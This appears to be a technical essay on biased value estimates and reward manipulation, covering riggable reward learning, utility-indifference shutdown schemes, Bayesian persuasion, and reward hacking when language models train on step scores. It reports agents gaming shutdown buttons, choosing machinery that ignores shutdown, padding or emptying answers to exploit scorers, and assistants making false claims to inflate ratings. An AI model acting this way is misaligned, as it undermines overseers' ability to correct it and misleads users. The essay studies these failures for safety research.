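If the errors in the two sets are independent, an error in Q₁ can still lead the agent to choose a bad action, but it no longer inflates the estimate of that action's value. In the example of ten worthless actions, the average estimate drops from 1.54 to 0.

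When the actions differ in value, this method tends to give estimates that are too low. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and each estimate again has a standard error of 1. The highest single estimate averages 1.20, while the double estimate averages 0.76 because Q₁ picks the better action 76% of the time. According to *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, this underestimation can make learning settle on values that aren't optimal.

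Other methods deliberately lower the estimates. TD3 (2018) trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) takes the minimum of any number of estimates for each action, then chooses the action with the highest minimum. For ten worthless actions and independent errors, taking the lower of two estimates reduces the average from 1.54 to about 0.67. With four estimates it is close to zero, and with more it becomes negative. The best number of estimates depends on the problem, so *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* adds a setting that adjusts the bias directly.

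Deep learning makes independent estimates harder to get. Double DQN, the best-known version for neural networks, uses the current network to choose the action and an older copy to evaluate it. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes this as only a partial remedy and instead trains two value functions, each providing targets for the other. Both functions still learn from the agent's experience, so a misleading camera angle is likely to make both estimates too high.

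### Influencing the reward function while learning it

An agent that learns what people want while it is acting may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out when this is possible. The paper describes a learning process as a rule that takes any complete history h of actions and observations and assigns a probability P(R | h) to each candidate reward function R. The average of the candidates, weighted by these probabilities, is the expected reward function.

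The process is unriggable if the agent's policy makes no difference to the expected reward function, whatever has happened so far, and riggable otherwise. It is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but can't change. This condition is stricter, so every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

Their main example is a child who asks a parent which career to follow. The child will adopt whichever reward function the parent names. Being a banker is worth 10, and being a doctor is worth 1. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child determines the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

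Now suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. But asking the mother is worse by 1 for a future banker and for a future doctor alike. The child accepts that loss to end up with the reward function that yields more. Armstrong and colleagues proved that any riggable process can produce this kind of sacrifice if its reward functions are suitably relabeled, and that no unriggable process can.

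They also trained agents on a small grid version of the problem. Money lies one step north of the start and a stethoscope one step south. The father stands one step west, the mother two steps east, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that has asked neither parent averages the two reward functions. The researchers took the mother's answer as correct, and compared the standard agent with one that always used the reward function the mother would give if asked.

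| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Correct reward | Correct reward of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Asks the father, then follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
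| The same answer from both, either equally likely | Asks the father, then follows his advice | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent knows in advance what the mother will say but walks over to hear it, since only her answer changes its reward function. In the second row, it avoids both parents because either one would tell it that the money is worth nothing. Its expectation of 4.9 is too high because it has chosen not to learn something it could easily predict.

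The third row is unriggable, since each parent is equally likely to give either answer. The agent can't make "banker" more likely, but it can still pick the nearer parent, who is the wrong one to ask. A chess example shows how much damage an agent can do even when the process is unriggable. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it may swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. The probability of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still chooses to swap, because it is then rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

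Armstrong and colleagues recommend basing the reward on what would have happened under a fixed default policy. For example, if an agent is told to follow the instructions that someone will put in an envelope in an hour, it can write the instructions itself. If it must instead follow the instructions that would have been there had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own. But the designer must specify that alternative history precisely, and Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while the agent is running to be riggable.

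Influence can also be less direct. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to people wearing them. The robot gets a reward of 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one. It also loses 1 for asking to see identification. People check only 1% of guests, and the robot loses 1 if they find that it made a mistake at the door. Half the guests are adults, and a guest's appearance correctly indicates their age two thirds of the time.

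For a guest who looks too young, giving a wristband earns the robot about 0.987 on average and refusing one earns 0, so the robot gives one to everybody. A robot rewarded only for its work at the door would judge guests by their appearance, and one rewarded only for its work at the bar would serve the right people. The problem appears when one robot does both jobs, because it produces the evidence that its later reward depends on. Armstrong and O'Rourke solve this by rewarding drinks according to whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification.

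### Compensating an agent for lost reward

In another line of research, an agent receives extra reward to make up for reward it expects to lose. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person ready to blow up an AI system at the first sign of misbehaviour. The system would have a reason to take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong proposed making it indifferent to the explosion. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), named for a system's willingness to let people correct it or turn it off, applied the idea to a shutdown button.

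A fixed reward for shutting down is hard to set. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to an agent, and its programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the shutdown button. The agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but doing either reduces the value of its normal operation by 1.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Discourage pressing | Encourage pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
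| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent leaves the button alone when shutting down is worth about as much as carrying on. But the value of carrying on changes as the agent works, so no fixed number stays right. Soares and colleagues therefore considered a compensatory reward. Let U_N be the reward for normal operation and U_S the reward for shutting down properly. After the agent takes action a, it receives the following on top of U_S if someone presses the button:

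f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

The first term makes up for the normal reward that the agent loses, and the second subtracts what it expects to get for shutting down. The agent's expected total is therefore E[U_N | not pressed, a] whether or not anyone presses the button. They proved that the agent won't give up any reward merely to change the probability of a press. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down.

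However, the agent can raise the first term by changing when the button stays unpressed. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. It can instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10, and the agent collects 10 even when the coin lands tails. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news.

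The forecast in this example is accurate, because the agent does earn 10 when the button stays unpressed. But the arm has removed all the bad outcomes from the cases the forecast covers, so the forecast no longer describes what the agent would have earned after tails. The same method makes reckless gambles attractive. A bet with a 1% chance of winning 1,000 is worth 10 on average, but an agent that arranges to be shut down whenever it loses treats the bet as worth 1,000. If the agent can't press the button itself, it may plan to do something destructive after a loss so that the programmers press it.

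Compensation also removes any reason to keep the shutdown system working. Suppose an agent is writing software for heavy machinery. If the machines stop on command, its normal reward is 50 and its shutdown reward is 0. If they don't stop, the rewards are 51 and −100.

| Machines | Shutdown reward | Compensation | Total if pressed | Total if not pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on command | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
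| Ignore the command | −100 | 151 | 51 | 51 |

The agent chooses the machines that ignore the command because the compensation covers the whole penalty for failing to stop them. It would choose them even if the penalty were a million. Soares and colleagues found the problem hard to fix because it follows directly from keeping the two totals equal. They say Armstrong's own version avoids the problem but leads the agent to act as if it held false beliefs, for instance by taking bad gambles.

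They were more hopeful about solving the problem of managing the news. The agent could receive what it would have earned in the same situation if nobody had pressed the button. After tails, it would receive 0, so building the arm would leave its expected total at 5. They left the details to later work.

The timing of the calculation matters too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a version in which the reward for shutting down equals the future reward the agent expects once it has reached the button. The agent can still have a reason to take a route that avoids the button. In one example, it accepts shutdown only because the detour carries a small penalty.

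Potential-based shaping also rewards a difference between two expected values, but it creates none of these incentives because the agent later loses whatever it gained from a high forecast. The agent keeps a compensatory reward, however, because the normal operation whose value it replaces never takes place.

### Whether a calibrated evaluator can be exploited

An evaluator is calibrated if, among all the cases she rates at 70%, the outcome happens 70% of the time. This requires more than errors that average zero. In the example where true values and errors varied equally, the highest of ten estimates averaged 2.18, while the chosen action was worth 1.09 on average. A calibrated evaluator who knew how noisy the estimates were would halve each one before reporting it. Her highest forecast would then average 1.09, matching the chosen action's average value, so selection alone would not produce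 an overestimate.

An agent can't raise a calibrated evaluator's forecast on average just by choosing which evidence she sees. If she updates by Bayes' rule and knows how the agent chose the evidence, the average of her possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, equals her present belief. For instance, if she now gives a plan a 30% chance of success, a test that might raise her forecast to 50% must also have some chance of lowering it. An agent whose reward is proportional to her forecast therefore earns the same reward on average whichever test it chooses.

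The result changes if the reward isn't proportional to the forecast. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. He and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses the investigation but has to report its result truthfully.

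The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts the guilty 30% if the investigation is complete. The prosecutor's best choice is a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 1,000 defendants, the test incriminates 300 guilty people and 300 innocent ones, and clears the other 400. An incriminated defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts all 600.

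The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions, and she correctly believes that the probability of guilt is 50% for those she convicts and 0% for those she acquits. These beliefs average 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which must equal the share of defendants who are guilty. But she gets no benefit from the test. She reaches the right verdict in 700 cases out of 1,000, the same number as if she acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

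How the agent's reward depends on the judge's belief determines which investigation it prefers:

| What the agent earns | No investigation | Prosecutor's test | Full investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The belief itself | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 if the belief is at least 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| The square of the belief | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| The square root of the belief | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
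| Any rise above the initial 0.3 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Kamenica and Gentzkow proved more generally that the agent does best by revealing everything if the reward curves upward as the belief increases, like the square, and by revealing nothing if it curves downward, like the square root. The last row shows that an agent rewarded only for rises in the forecast can gain even without deleting and restoring its work, because new evidence alone can raise the forecast.

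A stricter threshold limits the gain from persuasion. Since the evaluator's beliefs must average 0.3, they can reach a threshold t in at most 0.3/t of cases. At a threshold of 0.9, the prosecutor could get at most a third of defendants convicted, little more than the 30% who are guilty.

These results assume that the prosecutor and judge start with the same belief about how common guilt is, that the judge knows how the test works, and that the prosecutor can't falsify the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that he may withhold some results without changing the outcome, as long as the judge knows which test he ran and can verify whatever he reports. The prosecutor must also know her starting belief fairly precisely. Suppose he thinks 40% of defendants are guilty and so designs a test that incriminates two thirds of the innocent. If the true rate is 30%, an incriminated defendant has only a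 39% chance of being guilty, and the judge convicts nobody. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies how a prosecutor should choose a test when the judge knows the rate and the prosecutor doesn't.

If the evaluator's starting belief is wrong, evidence can shift her forecast on average, even when the reward is proportional to that forecast. Suppose 60% of an agent's plans succeed but she expects 30%. Full disclosure then raises her average forecast from 0.3 to 0.6. If 30% succeeded and she expected 60%, the agent would do better to disclose nothing. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* gives the example of a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work harder on a new policy. The bureaucrat's effort rises more and more slowly as he becomes more optimistic, so no policy experiment helps the politician if the two start with the same beliefs. The paper then examines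 what changes when their beliefs differ. Human raters often aren't calibrated to begin with, which raises further problems.

### Evidence that the agent can inflate

The agent in these examples selects evidence but can't secretly alter it. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed how much difference secret alteration makes. In its model, investors use a company's earnings to predict its future profits. The managers care about today's share price as well as later earnings, and they can raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for example by cutting spending on customer service. Investors can't observe how much the managers do this.

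If managers shift an amount b into this year, the company loses c(b) next year, and the cost of each extra pound rises as they shift more. Write r for the annual return that investors require, w for the share of their stock that managers expect to sell this year, and α for how much investors raise their forecast of annual earnings when current earnings go up by 1. Managers keep shifting earnings until the cost of the last pound reaches

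c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − w)] × [1 + wα/r]

If managers don't plan to sell (w = 0), the cost is 1 + r and they shift nothing, which is best for the company. With r = 0.1, w = 0.2 and α = 0.3, they will give up £2.20 of next year's earnings for the last extra £1 today, though they should give up no more than £1.10.

Suppose the cost is c(b) = 1.1b + 0.55b², in millions of pounds. Managers then shift £1 million every year, and the company loses £1.65 million each year because of the previous year's shifting. A company that would naturally earn £10 million therefore reports £9.35 million. Investors know that managers behave this way, so they add back the £0.65 million and correctly infer natural earnings of £10 million. Their forecast isn't too high, and the managers gain nothing from inflating earnings.

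The managers can't stop inflating earnings on their own, however. If they didn't shift earnings this year, the company would report £8.35 million. Investors would assume the usual inflation, infer natural earnings of £9 million, and cut the company's value by 0.3/0.1 × £1 million = £3 million. By their own reckoning, the managers would lose 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6 from the lower earnings and share price, and gain only 0.8 × 1.65/1.1 = 1.2 from next year's improvement. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if managers didn't inflate earnings and investors didn't expect it, but if investors stopped expecting it, managers could profit by starting again.

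The waste occurs because managers can secretly change the evidence and because each of them takes the investors' expectations as given. It doesn't depend on a threshold, since the managers' reward is proportional to the investors' forecast. The waste increases as investors rely more on current earnings. If α were 0.6 instead of 0.3, managers would shift £1.75 million a year and reduce annual earnings by about £1.86 million instead of £0.65 million. Stein suggests that start-ups may face less of this pressure because investors can learn little about their future from their current earnings.

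If investors could see how much of next year's earnings managers were shifting into this year, they would account for next year's loss. Inflating earnings would then lower the share price by more than it added to current earnings, so managers would have no reason to do it.

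## Step scores in the training of language models

A language model solving a maths problem also writes the text that a forecaster uses to judge its chances of success. The solution may run to thousands of words, and often a program can check only the final answer. If that answer is wrong, the model gets no information about where it went wrong. If every attempt at a hard problem fails, the model learns nothing from that problem. Engineers therefore often divide a solution into steps and score each one. They call a network that produces these scores a process reward model.

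A step's score can indicate whether the step is correct, or it can estimate the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. For PRM800K, a 2023 dataset, people labelled individual steps for correctness. Math-Shepherd, also from 2023, used Monte Carlo continuation instead. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the share of right answers becomes that step's score. If six of eight continuations succeed, the score is 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.15.

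The two kinds of score can disagree. A correct first step on a very hard problem may lead to the right answer only 10% of the time, while a step with a small mistake may lead to the right answer 90% of the time because the model usually notices and corrects the mistake. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which Monte Carlo labels were often worse than human ones.

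Formal proofs show the difference most clearly, because a program can check each step. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, took step scores from Lean, which checks proofs one command at a time. In a complete proof, every command scores 1. In a failed proof, the commands before the first error get one score, and those from the error onward get another. The model can't make Lean accept an invalid step, but a valid command may bring the proof no closer to completion, and Lean's check doesn't detect this.

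Kim and Yun interpret their method as a rough approximation of potential-based shaping, where the potential is the chance that the partial proof can still be completed. They gave each command credit only for its own score, because adding up later scores made training unstable. With 64 attempts per theorem, one model's success rate rose from 56.7% to 59.2% on one benchmark and stayed at about 19% on another.

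### Adding the scores or taking the lowest

Reinforcement learning normally sums rewards, which is a problem when the model controls the number of steps. Suppose the model can write either a three-step solution whose steps each score 0.9 or ten steps of filler that each score 0.8. The scorer gave the problem 0.5 before the model wrote anything, and rewards are undiscounted, as is usual for language models.

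| How the scores become a reward | Solution | Filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| Take the lowest score | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Add the changes and keep the last score | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Add the changes and subtract the last score at the end | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Adding the scores puts the filler far ahead, and each extra step of filler adds another 0.8. This can happen even when the scores are right, because a step that restates the problem contains no error and an accurate scorer of correctness should approve it. The model then keeps writing steps that correctly receive high scores.

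Taking the lowest score removes the reward for length, but it favours the solution here only because the filler scored lower. If each step of filler scored 0.95, the filler would get the higher reward again. An extra step can reduce the lowest score but never raise it, so this reward also encourages the model to leave out any step that might contain a mistake.

If only changes in the score are rewarded, the first step of filler earns 0.3 and the other nine earn nothing. The final subtraction removes that 0.3 too, so the two differ only in the reward for the right answer, as the shaping theorem requires.

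Rewarding the change in score at each step makes sense when the scores estimate the chance of success, but not when they measure whether each step is correct. Suppose three steps have correctness scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 because the middle one is wrong. The changes add up to 0.4, the same as for the sound solution, because the rise after the mistake cancels the fall. The minimum score, 0.1, does reflect the mistake. A good estimate of success would have stayed low until the model corrected the mistake.

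### What happened when researchers trained on step scores

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) noticed that engineers usually take the lowest step score when choosing among finished answers, but add the scores when training a model. They suspected that adding the scores was the main cause of reward hacking.

They trained a scorer on PRM800K, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. It worked well as a judge of finished answers. Choosing from 1,024 answers to each problem in the MATH test set, it picked a correct one 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote and 42.4% for a single answer.

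The researchers then used it to train three models on about 8,000 MATH problems, with eight answers per problem in each round. Some runs used only step scores, some used only final-answer checks, and others combined step scores with final-answer checks on a tenth of the problems.

When the step scores were added up, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25, with or without the answer checks. By training step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 39.5% before training. It had learned to write steps that looked like thinking without going on to solve the problem.

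A training example explains the collapse. The model wrote three steps of preliminary thinking, which scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, and then six steps of a failed solution, which scored 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. Each step gets credit for the sum of its own score and all later scores, so the thinking steps received 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and every solution step received a negative total. Training on this answer makes thinking more likely and solving less likely. If the model had stopped after the third step, its total score would have been 2.71 instead of 2.54.

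Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with an approximate minimum. They multiplied each score rᵢ by a weight that grows as the score falls:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T)

As T approaches zero, the lowest score gets all the weight, so every step up to the worst one receives that score as its credit and later steps receive none. The weights add up to 1, so the total can't exceed the highest single score, however long the answer is. In the example, with T = 1, all nine steps receive negative credit, and the first wrong step's credit is the most negative. The training runs used T = 0.1.

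The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks, in percent, with the minimum-based method wherever step scores are involved.

| Model | Before training | Step scores only | Final answers only | Step scores and 10% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

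The paper reports an average of 49.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with step scores alone, but the five results it lists average 48.3. The combined method's lead on that model comes almost entirely from AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and both alternatives scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, the three methods' averages are within 0.7 points of each other. The clearer benefit was speed, since runs with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of training on final answers alone.

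These results come from the best version saved during each run, so they leave out what happened later. Every run with step scores alone eventually produced reward hacking. In one, the step reward kept rising after training step 270 while the share of right answers fell sharply. The model had begun to write "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The scorer gave these replies high scores because it processes text from left to right and rates each step without information about whether anything follows. Cheng and colleagues attribute the hacking to that design, but using the minimum step score as the reward probably contributed too, because a reply with one harmless line has no weak step to lower its reward. Checking a tenth of the final answers greatly reduced the problem. Cheng and colleagues conclude that hacking is inevitable when training relies on step scores alone.

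Another hack came from how the training compared answers. One version subtracted the average score per step from every step, so answers with more steps lost more. Suppose two answers each have a total of 0.8 and the average per step is 0.3. An answer written as one step keeps 0.5, while one written as four steps gets −0.4. The model learned to put everything into one very long step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps. Subtracting an average per token, the small unit of text that the model produces, avoided this.

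In a run with doubled step scores and some answer checks, training collapsed at step 365 for a different reason. Until step 360, none of the correct answers were highly repetitive. Then the model began to produce long, repetitive answers that still ended in the right result. The answer checker rewarded them, and accuracy collapsed within five updates. The researchers tried giving these answers no reward, but the model began producing other kinds of repetition that their detector missed. Better step scores might have caught the repetition, but subtracting the last score at the end would not have helped, because the answer checker was rewarding it.

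### Rewarding progress towards an answer

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, listed step-level reward models among its unsuccessful attempts in its 2025 report on the reasoning model R1. It gave three reasons: general reasoning is hard to divide into well-defined steps; automatic labels for those steps were unsatisfactory, and human labels were hard to scale; and a learned scorer leads to reward hacking and needs resource-intensive retraining. DeepSeek still found such scorers useful for ranking finished answers and guiding searches, which fits the contrast that Cheng and colleagues observed.

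*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) instead scored a step by how much it changed the chance that a second model, the prover, would succeed if it continued the solution. If the prover would succeed 30% of the time before a step and 50% afterwards, the step earns 0.2. The prover must be neither too strong nor too weak, because a prover that always succeeds or always fails gives good and bad steps the same score. Compared with rewarding only the final answer, adding these step rewards made training five to six times as sample-efficient and raised accuracy by more than 6%.

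A trained network predicts the changes, so the model's text can exploit the network's errors. The training rule also credits each step only with its own change. A step that raises the forecast too much keeps its credit even when a later step lowers it, so the shaping theorem's guarantee doesn't cover this method.

Engineers can also score steps using the model's own confidence. After each step, they measure the probability the model assigns to the known correct answer, and reward any increase. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention two such methods in *TACO*. PACR (2025) rewards confidence that keeps rising, and MIG (2026) rewards gains over the highest confidence reached so far.

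The total depends heavily on how the gains are counted. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 0.2 to 0.6, drops to 0.3, returns to 0.6 and reaches 0.8. In the last column, it then falls to 0.1 before the solution ends.

| What counts | Ends at 0.8 | Falls to 0.1 at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Every rise | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rises above the previous highest level | 0.6 | 0.6 |

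A high-water mark keeps the model from being rewarded twice for the same progress, but it doesn't take away any reward when the model abandons a correct answer.

Here the forecaster is the model itself, so its text can easily change the forecast. Once it has written "the answer is 12", it will almost certainly give 12 as its answer. In one example, 12 is right and the model initially gives it a probability of 0.3. If the model guesses without reasoning first, that probability rises to about 1 three times in ten and falls to about 0 otherwise. The average change is zero, so guessing earns nothing on average if both increases and decreases count. If only increases count, guessing earns 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average.

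### When rewards depend on the rest of the group

Many of these systems use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer's reward r becomes an advantage:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, proved that this procedure contains a kind of step score, even when only final answers earn a reward. Suppose three of six answers begin with the same sentence, and one of those three is right, as are two of the other three. The shared opening effectively gets a score of 1/3, the success rate of the answers that begin with it. That is below the group's average of 1/2, so training makes the opening less likely, even though one answer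 that used it was right.

This is Monte Carlo continuation without a separate scorer, so there is no learned forecast that the text could inflate. The proof assumes a common version of GRPO with one update per batch. The step scores are useful only where answers begin with exactly the same words, which Sullivan and Koller found to be common.

The same normalization makes potential-based shaping much less useful. With the final subtraction, shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to every answer's total. This number is the same for all answers to a problem, because they start from the same prompt, so subtracting the group mean removes it. If each answer gets one total reward, shaping is safe but has no effect, and a group in which every answer fails still gives no training signal. To get a signal from that group, the engineer must keep the last forecast, which loses the guarantee.

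That forecast can strongly influence training even if it has a small weight, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Suppose one answer out of eight is right and gets a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The right answer's advantage is √7, or about 2.65. Now suppose all eight are wrong, but a forecaster gives one of them an extra 0.001. That answer has the same advantage, so training reinforces it as strongly as the right answer. When every answer is wrong, a forecast error that would hardly matter beside a true reward can therefore determine what the model learns.

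Normalizing each step separately can also undo the cancellation that the theorem depends on. Suppose a forecast rises by 0.4 at one step and falls by 0.4 at the next. If the group's average change is zero at both steps but its standard deviation is 0.2 at the first and 0.4 at the second, the normalized rewards are 2 and −1. They total 1, whereas the original changes total zero.

### Rewarding useful tool calls

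Feng and colleagues trained a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. Cropping can reveal the answer or hide it. To reward only helpful calls, they interrupted the model just before its first tool call and again after it had reasoned about the result, and asked for a short answer each time. A program gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. The reward for using the tool was the second score minus the first.

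| Answer before the call | Answer after the call | Sum of the scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −2 | 0 |

They also tested the sum, which gives the most reward to a model that writes its answer early and doesn't need the tool. With the sum, the accuracy reward rose fastest at first but ended lower than with ordinary GRPO. On five benchmarks, the model trained on the difference averaged 72.0% and the one trained on the sum averaged 67.5%.

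The checker has the right answer, so persuasive but wrong text can't raise its scores. Each answer has only one difference, and a model can't increase it by calling the tool repeatedly. But the model affects the first score, and a worse first answer leaves more room for improvement. Writing the answer early removes that room, so the difference discourages early answers.

Normalization within the group can turn this into a penalty for already knowing the answer. Suppose all eight answers use the tool and end up right, but four were right before the call. All eight get the same final reward, so the final reward favours none of them. The tool rewards are 0 for the four that were already right and 2 for the others, which become −1 and 1 after normalization. The model can avoid the penalty by not calling the tool when it knows the answer, which is the intended behaviour. It could also avoid the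 penalty by keeping its reasoning vague until after the call.

Two features of the method limit the damage. The tool reward has a weight of only 0.15, compared with 1 for the final answer. Feng and colleagues also assign credit or blame for the final answer only to the parts of the text responsible for it. When a call turns a right answer into a wrong one, they switch off the tool reward and penalise the code and the reasoning that followed it. The trained model wrote shorter responses and answered faster than similar systems, so it seems to have learned mostly what was intended. Feng and colleagues say the difference is more resistant to this kind of hacking than the sum, but they don't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

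### Rewarding progress on long tasks

*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) applied progress rewards to longer jobs, such as rebuilding a shop's database from damaged files. A program generates a complete, correct version of the database, then corrupts the files that the agent will see. The grading code keeps the correct version and compares the agent's files with it at each stage of the work to produce a progress score Φ between 0 and 1.

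This score measures what the agent has completed and doesn't predict what it will achieve. The agent can change it only by changing its files. Each stage counts once, and its credit can't exceed the lowest credit among the stages it depends on. For example, a correct sales total calculated from a wrong table earns nothing. Before accepting a task, the researchers also tried 14 ways of cheating, such as submitting empty or copied files, and required each to score zero. An agent might still find a way to cheat that they didn't test.

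The reward for a whole attempt is

R = (1 if the agent submits work that passes the final check, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ(final state)

The agent receives the second part as changes in Φ after each turn. Deleting and restoring work therefore earns nothing overall, but the last score stays in the total. Hu and colleagues left out the final subtraction because so many attempts fail. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail 66% of the time, and at a 1% success rate this rises to 92%. In one test, all 192 attempts at a set of database tasks earned nothing from the final check, but progress differed within all 24 groups.

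They state that this gives up the guarantee of potential-based shaping. A successful attempt earns 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25, so a failure never earns more than a success. But a policy that succeeds less often can still earn a higher average reward. Suppose one policy succeeds 10% of the time and its failures reach an average progress of 0.9. Its average reward is 0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.9, or about 0.33. Another policy succeeds 25% of the time but makes no progress when it fails, so it averages 0.31. Hu and colleagues proved that such a reversal is possible only if the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

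This limit applies to the reward before normalization. They point out that when every attempt in a group fails, the usual normalization cancels the weight of 0.25, so progress becomes the entire objective. They consider this safe only because the score measures real progress towards a known answer. If a learned forecaster replaced this score, the agent would have a reason to exploit the forecaster's errors in those groups.

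Evidence that progress rewards improve results is still limited. Hu and colleagues compared several rewards on a model with 9 billion parameters, using 18 test tasks and five attempts at each. Training on changes in progress raised the average score from 0.25 to 0.29, while rewarding only success left it at 0.25. The model fully solved the task in 7% of attempts with progress rewards and 6% without, a difference of about one of the 90 attempts.

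They also tried rewarding the level of progress after each turn instead of the change in progress. The average score was again 0.29, but the agents took longer, and more of them reached the text limit before submitting their work.

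## Human feedback given before the outcome is known

A program can compare a half-rebuilt database with the correct version at any time, but nobody can tell whether a shopping assistant recommended the right television until the customer has taken it home. If a company asks for a rating at the end of the conversation, the customer has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and she bases much of that guess on what the assistant just told her.

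When a rating given before the outcome is known becomes the assistant's reward, that reward includes the rater's forecast, which nobody later subtracts. The assistant can raise the forecast by giving better advice or by making poor advice sound better. Even a correct forecast can mislead an agent if a reward model treats it as reward. An assistant that talks to its own rater can also make the forecast wrong.

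### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, defined what such a rating measures and what could replace it. Suppose the conversation ends at time k and the user then acts for N steps. Her utility is the discounted reward from what follows:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), summed from t = k to t = k + N

Here sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ is her action, and r depends on her preferences. The state includes facts she can't see yet, such as whether a television has the feature she needs, so anyone who estimates U in advance has to average over the possible states.

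The foresight and hindsight values are both averages of U when the user acts on what the assistant told her. The foresight value uses the user's own beliefs at the end of the conversation, while the hindsight value uses a world model that hasn't read the conversation.

Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television, and the only television in the shop has a 30% chance of being 8K. Buying it is worth 1 to her if it is 8K and −1 if it isn't, and buying nothing is worth 0.

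| What the assistant says | Her belief that it has 8K | What she does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The listing doesn't say | 30% | Leaves | 0 | 0 |
| It has 8K | 90% | Buys it | 0.8 | −0.4 |

The false claim raises the foresight value by changing what she believes about the television. It can affect the hindsight value only by changing what she buys, and because the television is a bad purchase, it lowers that value.

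Liang and colleagues turned this into a training method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A real or simulated user consults the assistant and makes a decision. The world model then simulates what happens, and the user gives a rating after seeing the result. Because the outcome is simulated, people aren't exposed to the real consequences of bad advice, and the company doesn't have to wait for them.

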